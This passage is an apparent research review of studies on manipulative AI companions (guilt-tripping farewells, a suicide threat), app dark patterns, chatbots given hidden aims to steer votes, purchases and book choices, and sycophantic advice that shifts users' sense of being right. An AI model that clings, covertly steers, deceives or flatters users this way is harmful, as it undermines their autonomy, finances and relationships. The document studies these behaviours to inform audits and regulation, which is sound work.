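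Interviews with real users make it less likely that companions' clinging is just an artifact of tests with simulated users. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their experiences. These people probably had more to tell than most, so the study can't establish how common the behaviour is, but it shows that it occurs in relationships that mattered to the user.

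### Buttons, prices and diaries

Evidence of design is much stronger for the parts of an app that no language model writes. If the "subscribe" button is large and the way to decline is a tiny X, someone at the company designed them that way. Researchers call such features dark patterns, meaning interface choices that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended that.

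Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, looked for dark patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the most used apps of their type on a list of more than 130. One researcher followed a script through each app, from sign-up to a paid subscription and its cancellation, and recorded the screen. Two others independently annotated the recordings of the later stages and compared their annotations. They counted 276 dark patterns, of which 87 hid or distorted information, such as a claim of "infinite" memory. Another 100 skewed the user's choices, more than half of them by making one option more prominent. The remaining 89 fitted neither group. Annotators disagreed twice as often about these as about the rest, partly because they could not always distinguish marketing from a dark pattern.

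Several features used the relationship itself to sell. Replika puts the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen, where it expresses pleasure at purchases made for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika award levels that track the "relationship" and unlock, for example, greater intimacy. Replika's companion also keeps a diary of what it "did" while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite them to confide more.

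Rauh and colleagues also told each chatbot that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most expressed sadness or asked why, and Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers tested each app with only one such message, during a single visit in November 2025, so the replies illustrate the behavior De Freitas counted but don't provide a new estimate of how often it occurs.

### Benchmarks for the underlying models

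Companion apps run on language models, and some of their clinging may come from those models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models directly with a fixed set of 660 prompts and used three of those models to judge all the replies, including their own. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The average was 77% in the category the paper calls user retention.

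User retention here means cultivating a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, so the 77% doesn't measure how often a chatbot tries to stop people leaving. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and they could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products. The 48% includes replies that help with crime or misinformation, which are harmful but not manipulation as defined here. The differences between models are more informative than the averages. On the same retention prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% and Llama 3 70B scored 97%, so developers' choices could make a large difference. All of these models are now old.

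In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave four models 368 prompts, drawn partly from what users say about their AI companions, and sorted the replies by whether they reinforced companionship, kept a boundary or did neither. Reinforcing replies were by far the most common in all four models (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4), none of which is sold as a companion. Later research found that relationship-seeking behaviour is rising across 100 models. A warm answer to a lonely person can be the right one, so a high rate of reinforcing replies is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove harm.

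Later benchmarks try to separate warmth from help. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests models in Chinese and English. Models built for role-play gave the most immersive conversations but ranked near the bottom overall because they offered little real support. *CompanionSafe* (2026) runs longer dialogues with simulated users, each with a detailed life history. In one dialogue, a user wants a receipt and wants to leave, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the receipt and lets the user go. This is a single example from a general-purpose model, but it suggests that a small, recent model can easily let a user leave politely.

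### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting how people behave, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. That harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Regulators have been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2025.

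An extra 80 seconds of chat would fall far short of that threshold. A regulator would need to show that a year of such goodbyes harmed someone, for example by making her dependent on the app or leading her to spend money she could not afford, and the farewell experiments did not follow anyone for that long. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the European Commission's guidelines treat companionship systems designed for engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices.

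It is also unclear how the ban applies to behaviour that a model learned in training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines to mean that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. A company would find it harder to call the behaviour incidental if it had seen an audit of its own app and changed nothing.

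California took a different approach in *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have procedures for users who mention suicide. People can sue for at least $1,000. The law has no general ban on manipulative ways of prolonging a chat. An earlier draft would have required regular independent audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

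Telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to make manipulative goodbyes much less effective. De Freitas's team told every participant that Jessie was an AI, and the tactics still worked. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology who co-wrote a taxonomy of chatbot dark patterns, similarly told Karpas that very few users are confused about what they are talking to, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from reacting socially.

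Washington and Oregon have gone further, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The House text of Washington's law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), closely matches the audit's findings. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account. But this applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the product at minors. The most effective tactic, with messages such as "I want to say one more thing", may also fall outside the rule because it simulates none of those feelings, unless a court counts it as discouraging a break. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that critics object to leaving such questions to private lawsuits.

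China's draft rules for emotional companionship services avoided the problem by basing the provider's duty on what the user asks for instead of the tone of the reply. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), providers must not make it harder for users to leave and must stop the interaction on request. Under that rule, a provider could not lawfully answer a goodbye with an attempt to keep the user talking, even a charming one, and the rule protects adults as well as children. Regulators adopted the final measures in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

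## Experiments in which chatbots secretly try to change users' minds

A company, advertiser or political group could try to change what users believe or buy by adding a few hidden sentences to a chatbot's standing instructions. In experiments where chatbots had such hidden aims, the effect ranged from about 1 percentage point on a political question to almost 40 on the choice of a book.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

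The most realistic test found the smallest effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The others used the same chatbot without those instructions.

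The instructions told the chatbot to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income. It could do so only once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted. Someone asking whether software might replace her job could therefore get an ordinary answer that included a brief remark supporting or criticizing the policy.

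By the end, the covert remarks had moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side. On a yes-or-no version of the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, that was roughly 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. One comparison group then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

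Velez and colleagues partly attribute the gap to how rarely the covert argument came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks had raised it with a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave every group an economics story in the daily news digest and suggestions for economic topics to discuss. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. When the chatbot did make the argument, it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

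The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their weaker effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the instructions reached, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

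The comparison favours open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the chat, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of covert remarks on those they reached was 0.14, about two fifths of the open effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and these people differed from the rest in what they talked about, so the result only hints that covert remarks have a brief effect that then fades.

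### What open persuasion can do

When a conversation is about the disputed subject from the start, chatbots can beat trained people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI's lead over 19 professional canvassers was 5.9 points. (These points measure average agreement, so they are not comparable with the 21 percentage points above, which count supporters of a proposal.)

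In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from how much the AI said. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it.

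Giving someone 37 checkable claims on the subject under discussion informs her judgement, and she can reject the claims, so it is not manipulation as defined here. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tested the same kind of influence on 19,145 people and found leading models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. This does not show that the models were more manipulative than the advertisements.

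But the debating results are still relevant to manipulation, because people could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. A chatbot that wins an argument with false claims has deceived its user, even if it argues openly. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of objections. The length and speed of replies are therefore worth watching, along with any checks the developer makes on their accuracy.

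These effects faded too. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The donation effect had disappeared after four and a half months.

### Steering purchases and personal decisions

In other experiments, users brought a decision to a chatbot that had a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a clothes shop, or dealing with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a subscription whose fees eventually exceeded the budget, or blaming oneself for the quarrel. People rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

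One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a secret target among the harmful options and earned points for steering people to it. A third had the same goal and incentive, plus a list of psychological tactics. In the money problems, 61% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the second version and 60% with the third. With the helpful version, the figure was 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% with the second version, 41% with the third and 13% with the helpful one.

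The list of tactics therefore added almost nothing to these shifts. But the gap between the groups overstates the effect of the secret steering, because the helpful chatbot moved people towards the good option in about 30% of decisions, and the secretly steered users didn't get that help. They were also choosing for an imaginary person among products with no brand names, so they had little to base their choices on except the descriptions and the chatbot.

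Akbulut and colleagues tested covert aims on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments involved small sums that participants believed were real money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for or against a public policy, or for one of two investment funds or food supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same covert goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

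The model's effects were strongest in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake a bonus on their choice. Both were also more persuasive than the cards on policy opinions and petition-signing. In health, the version with manipulative tactics reversed more preferences than the cards, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model duller on health, since people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

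In the policy conversations, 30% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for such tactics, and 9% did when they did not. The two versions usually changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though the model may have used them when a user was already resisting. Together with Sabour's result, this suggests that the hidden goal matters more than the tactics. An audit that counts guilt trips, as the farewell study did, could pass a chatbot that steers people with a calm but selective account of their options.

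Akbulut's experiment measures how easily the model can steer people, which is not quite the same as measuring harm. The model pushed some people towards the risky fund and others towards the safe one, and neither choice was plainly against their interests.

### A bookshop with a hidden sponsor

Advertising gives companies a reason to steer users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it offered as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

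The last column of the table shows how well people spotted the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the column gives the average score.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Spotting score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
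| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to sell. It then praised the sponsored books, but they sold best when it attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly in a sentence or two, which predicted sales better than the praise did. Checking the accuracy of such a description might not reveal to a reader that the chatbot had undersold the book she would have liked most.

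Afterwards people could swap their book for $1, and about two thirds in every group wanted the dollar. Persuaded readers kept their books as often as anyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But the chatbots were influencing the choice of a book that most people valued at less than a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen the labels all along.

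### Whether users notice

In the bookshop experiment, only 22% of readers who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% did when it was told to hide its intent. Those who suspected something could usually name the right book.

In Sabour's experiment, at least three quarters of the people who used a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. The researchers never asked directly about hidden motives, but some people mentioned them. In the money problems, 13% of people using the simpler manipulative chatbot and 29% of those using the one with psychological tactics did so, compared with nobody in the neutral group. In the emotional problems, no more than 10% of any group did. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

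People who received even the restrained remarks about basic income rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. They trusted it as much as the other groups did and used it as often, so a company that used such remarks to shift opinion slightly would lose little business.

People have even less information to judge by when they don't know they are talking to an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored replies to each user's inferred age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended.

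People's suspicions about who is steering a conversation are also unreliable. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for about a month with a companion chatbot called Day. Before each session, a second AI model read the whole chat history, updated a psychological profile of the user and set goals for the conversation, such as exploring the source of someone's feelings of guilt. Day also had instructions either to explore a subject in depth or to switch between subjects. The participants learned of these goals only when the researchers revealed them in an interview at the end.

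Half of the participants had already felt that Day sometimes had an agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. After the reveal, all 22 saw their conversations differently. One called Day the "mastermind". Another had believed that Day had learned to avoid painful subjects, but that version had been instructed never to go into depth. Others didn't mind, including a woman who said she could use a vacuum cleaner without thinking about how it worked.

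So participants inferred an agenda when the chatbot was pushy, and they mistook some behavior that came from fixed instructions for sensitivity. They might have worried less about a chatbot that had a more harmful aim but was less pushy. The group was small, young and recruited through personal contacts, and Day was designed to learn about people, not to change their opinions. But the study does identify a design feature that users could not see, a private profile and a list of goals that shaped every reply.

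Noticing manipulation may not be enough to resist it. The "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled the spotting score but did not significantly reduce sales. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested a tool for defending users against manipulative messages, sensibly measured separately whether people flagged a suspicious message and whether they then chose the option the chatbot was steering them towards.

### Why the results differ

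The largest difference between these experiments is who raised the subject. Velez's chatbot had to wait for an opening to slip in a sentence or two about something the user had not asked about. A reader looking for a book, or a woman asking whether her partner is manipulative, has already raised the subject, so everything the chatbot says next can favour one option.

The studies also differed in whether participants already had an opinion. The voters had one on basic income before the covert arguments began, and nearly all of those arguments went against it, whereas nobody had a prior opinion about an invented investment fund or an unbranded fitness tracker. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because views on it should be fairly easy to change, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

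The amount of money at stake probably affects how easily a chatbot can sway people, though the evidence is thin. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person, and all of them knew which they were talking to. Neither changed how much people gave. In the experiment with a £1 bonus, the AI did change how much people gave, but it had instructions to win donations, so the larger sum is only one possible reason for the difference.

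Finally, most of the large effects were measured minutes after a single session. That is long enough to sell a book or an investment, since a purchase stands even if the enthusiasm wears off. It tells us less about political opinions, which have to last until an election. None of these experiments tested how a hidden aim affects people who ask for advice from a chatbot they have used for months, such as someone who confides in the same one every evening.

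## Experiments on flattering personal advice

A chatbot can change what someone decides by telling them they are right, even if it has no hidden aim. Two overlapping groups of researchers have tested how this affects people who ask for advice about their own lives, first in single conversations and then over three weeks.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure more than agreement with factual mistakes, so they defined social sycophancy as affirming the user herself, including her actions, views and self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting her, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies that she did what was right for her.

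They measured the action endorsement rate, which is the share of approving replies among those that explicitly approve or disapprove of what the user did or plans to do. A language model classified the replies, and its labels mostly matched those of two human annotators.

Between March and August 2025, the researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three collections of messages. The first held 3,027 requests for advice that a columnist or a Reddit user had already answered. Of the human answers that took a side, 39% approved of the user's actions. The models' average was 87%, and the lowest rate for any model was 77%.

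The second collection came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins. The top commenter told him he should have taken them home, while GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up.

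The third collection contained 6,560 sentences in which someone described a potentially harmful action, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved of the action in 47% of the replies that took a side. Approval ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, so this behaviour depends heavily on how a developer builds the model.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, where the difference was 48 points, the models approved more than twice as often as people. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the harmful statements had no human answers for comparison.

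The rate also leaves out most of the replies, because most took no clear side. The counts in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues imply that, across all replies to the advice requests, the models explicitly approved in about 25% and disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The models therefore differed from people more in how rarely they disapproved than in how often they approved. They explicitly approved of only about a tenth of the harmful statements, but in many of the other replies they simply helped with the request, which a user could reasonably take as approval.

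The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, so the human approval rate was bound to be zero, and a chatbot answering at random would have approved of half the posters. The chatbots' 51% could come from flattery or from poor judgement. The advice requests are better evidence because people's answers to them included both approval and disapproval.

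Reddit readers are also an odd standard for good advice. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the main findings but questions the human comparison. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's argument that top-rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers. They agree that nobody knows how close friends would compare. If friends approved just as often, chatbots would not look unusually flattering, but someone who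 had already talked to her friends would still not get a second opinion from a chatbot.

### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law finds out. Each participant read one reply, which either said they were not at fault or agreed with the Reddit verdict that they were.

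In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were polite and ran on GPT-4o.

Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better or changing something about themselves. The table shows how the flattered group's average differed from the criticised group's, in points and as a percentage.

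| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (+62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (+43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

In the live chats, people who had talked to the critical version rated themselves at about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale, while those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves at about 5.2. The effects were smaller than in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people have far more information about their own quarrels than a chatbot has.

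These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether anyone apologised. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from the imagined dilemmas, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. But the other person was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by apologising.

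It is also unclear how many people in the live chats should have apologised. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, such as a partner's hurt feelings over a visit to an ex's art show. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so they were not mistaken to feel more in the right. The result is still worrying because the chatbot's opinion moved people by a full point, even though the researchers had assigned that opinion at random before the chatbot received any details of the conflict.

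Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering version's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted it more, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to use it again. When participants described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those who used the flattering version called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who used the critical version.

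### Why tone and disclosure made no difference

A company might hope to fix this by making its chatbot sound less like a friend. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like and the other warm and casual. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both styles carried the same verdict, so a neutral tone left the flattering part in place. (Training a model to be warm may be another matter, since training can change the verdict along with the tone.)

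In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who were told an AI wrote the replies trusted the source less and thought the replies were worse, but the replies influenced them just as much. People seem to judge the adviser and the advice separately. Someone who reads a good reason to think she behaved well may still accept it even if she distrusts its source.

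Stronger warnings had little more effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to the flattering chatbot about a real conflict, with either a permanent banner or no banner. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, similar to the disclosure California requires, had no detectable effect on any measure. Two other banners warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and one added that this had been shown to harm relationships. Both reduced trust in the chatbot and willingness to return to it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends.

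The warnings may still have a small benefit. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the margins of error for how much people felt in the right extend to about 0.2. But the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, which may explain why they failed. A warning gives people a general reason to doubt the chatbot, while its kind replies are about their own quarrel. People also tend to assume that such warnings apply to others.

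The chatbot's explicit approval of what the user did is therefore the design feature behind these results. Changing the chatbot's tone or adding a label does not remove that approval.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, so their experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from each. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version and say that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. In a news report from Stanford (2026), Cheng also worried that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, a longer-term effect that one conversation cannot test.

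In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. They built three versions of a chatbot on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one agreed with users and supported their reasoning. The challenging one questioned their views and pointed out flaws. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models tend to flatter by default, a second pass edited each of the neutral version's replies to remove any leftover validation.

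In the first study, 228 people said what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* of 0.77 and 0.64). They had no clear preference between the two for practical advice and new perspectives. In the second study, 391 people talked to the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic version higher on understanding and reassurance (*d* of 0.54 and 0.73), the two things the first group had preferred to get from someone close to them, but no higher on practical advice.

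In the third study, 592 people had one such conversation and then thought about raising the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

For the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which users might be acting unwisely, because flattery could do the most harm there. The effects may be weaker in everyday use, which covers many safer topics. They could also be stronger, because many commercial chatbots remember earlier sessions and these did not.

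People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. By the end, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19), which left people in the sycophantic group nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), but reported spending as much time with other people.

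Even across many users, differences this small would matter only if they last, and the researchers did not follow participants beyond the three weeks. The result for social satisfaction needs more caution than the one for advice-seeking, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance, and flattery significantly affected only one, the preference for asking the chatbot. It had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The satisfaction result also comes from comparing the sycophantic version with the neutral one, so it does not establish that people would have been happier with no chatbot.

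Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This is plausible, since a friend who is tired or has her own views is seldom as easy to talk to. But the researchers randomised only which chatbot people used, so something other than feeling understood could explain the drop.

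### Whether flattery turns people against each other

A simpler explanation for the drop in satisfaction was that chatbots that always take the user's side might teach people to think worse of everyone they quarrel with. This would fit how Cheng and colleagues had explained their own results. In their live chats, the flattering version mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did, and it considered that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. The researchers suggested that the flattering version kept users' attention on themselves, which made them less willing to make amends.

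Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on 1,099 more people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person measurably more than those who had used the neutral version, and they were not measurably worse at taking that person's perspective. In the three-week trial, though, the sycophantic version's advice had again been more self-focused than the neutral version's, and as one-sided as Cheng and colleagues had described.

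The two findings do not contradict each other outright. A woman can decide that she did nothing wrong without deciding that her partner did, so users could feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. Users may also have read the neutral version's replies as approval, despite the editing. A more troubling possibility for the earlier study is that much of its effect came from the critical chatbot. Being told eight times that they had behaved unacceptably could make almost anyone more willing to apologise, and flattery might have left that willingness roughly unchanged.

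Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) discussed their opinions with an ordinary chatbot, with one of two flattering versions of it, or with a version designed to be objective. They lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the flattering versions.

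The best test so far of flattery against no advice comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make the same criticism of Cheng and colleagues, that they did not compare the chatbot with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

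The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet after using it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. If they had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, they should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning and the effect almost disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than those who had decided alone.

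Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that people learn something even from a biased adviser. A chatbot that mostly agrees with the user can still mention something the user had missed, and on problems with a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot were slightly more accurate. On this account, extra flattery does harm by replacing useful advice. The woman who asks about her silent partner may be no worse off than if she had asked nobody, but worse off than if the chatbot had also suggested what his silence might mean.

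It's uncertain how far this applies to quarrels. The convergence was similar in moral decisions, but sharing $3 with a stranger involves no hurt feelings or shared history. A chatbot's information about a user's partner also comes only from the user, so it may have few facts to offer that she has overlooked. An experiment would settle much of this if it compared how right people felt about a real conflict after using a flattering, neutral or critical chatbot, or no chatbot.

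### Whether people choose flattery

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

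Many people would therefore choose a flattering chatbot if offered a menu of personalities. But 45% chose a version that did not flatter them, even though each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges, too short for anyone to find out whether the advice was good. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together, these results suggest that people like about as much flattery as commercial chatbots already supply, which would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it. According to Meng's letter, a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users. The second study by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this concern, since people rated the neutral version lower on both understanding and reassurance.

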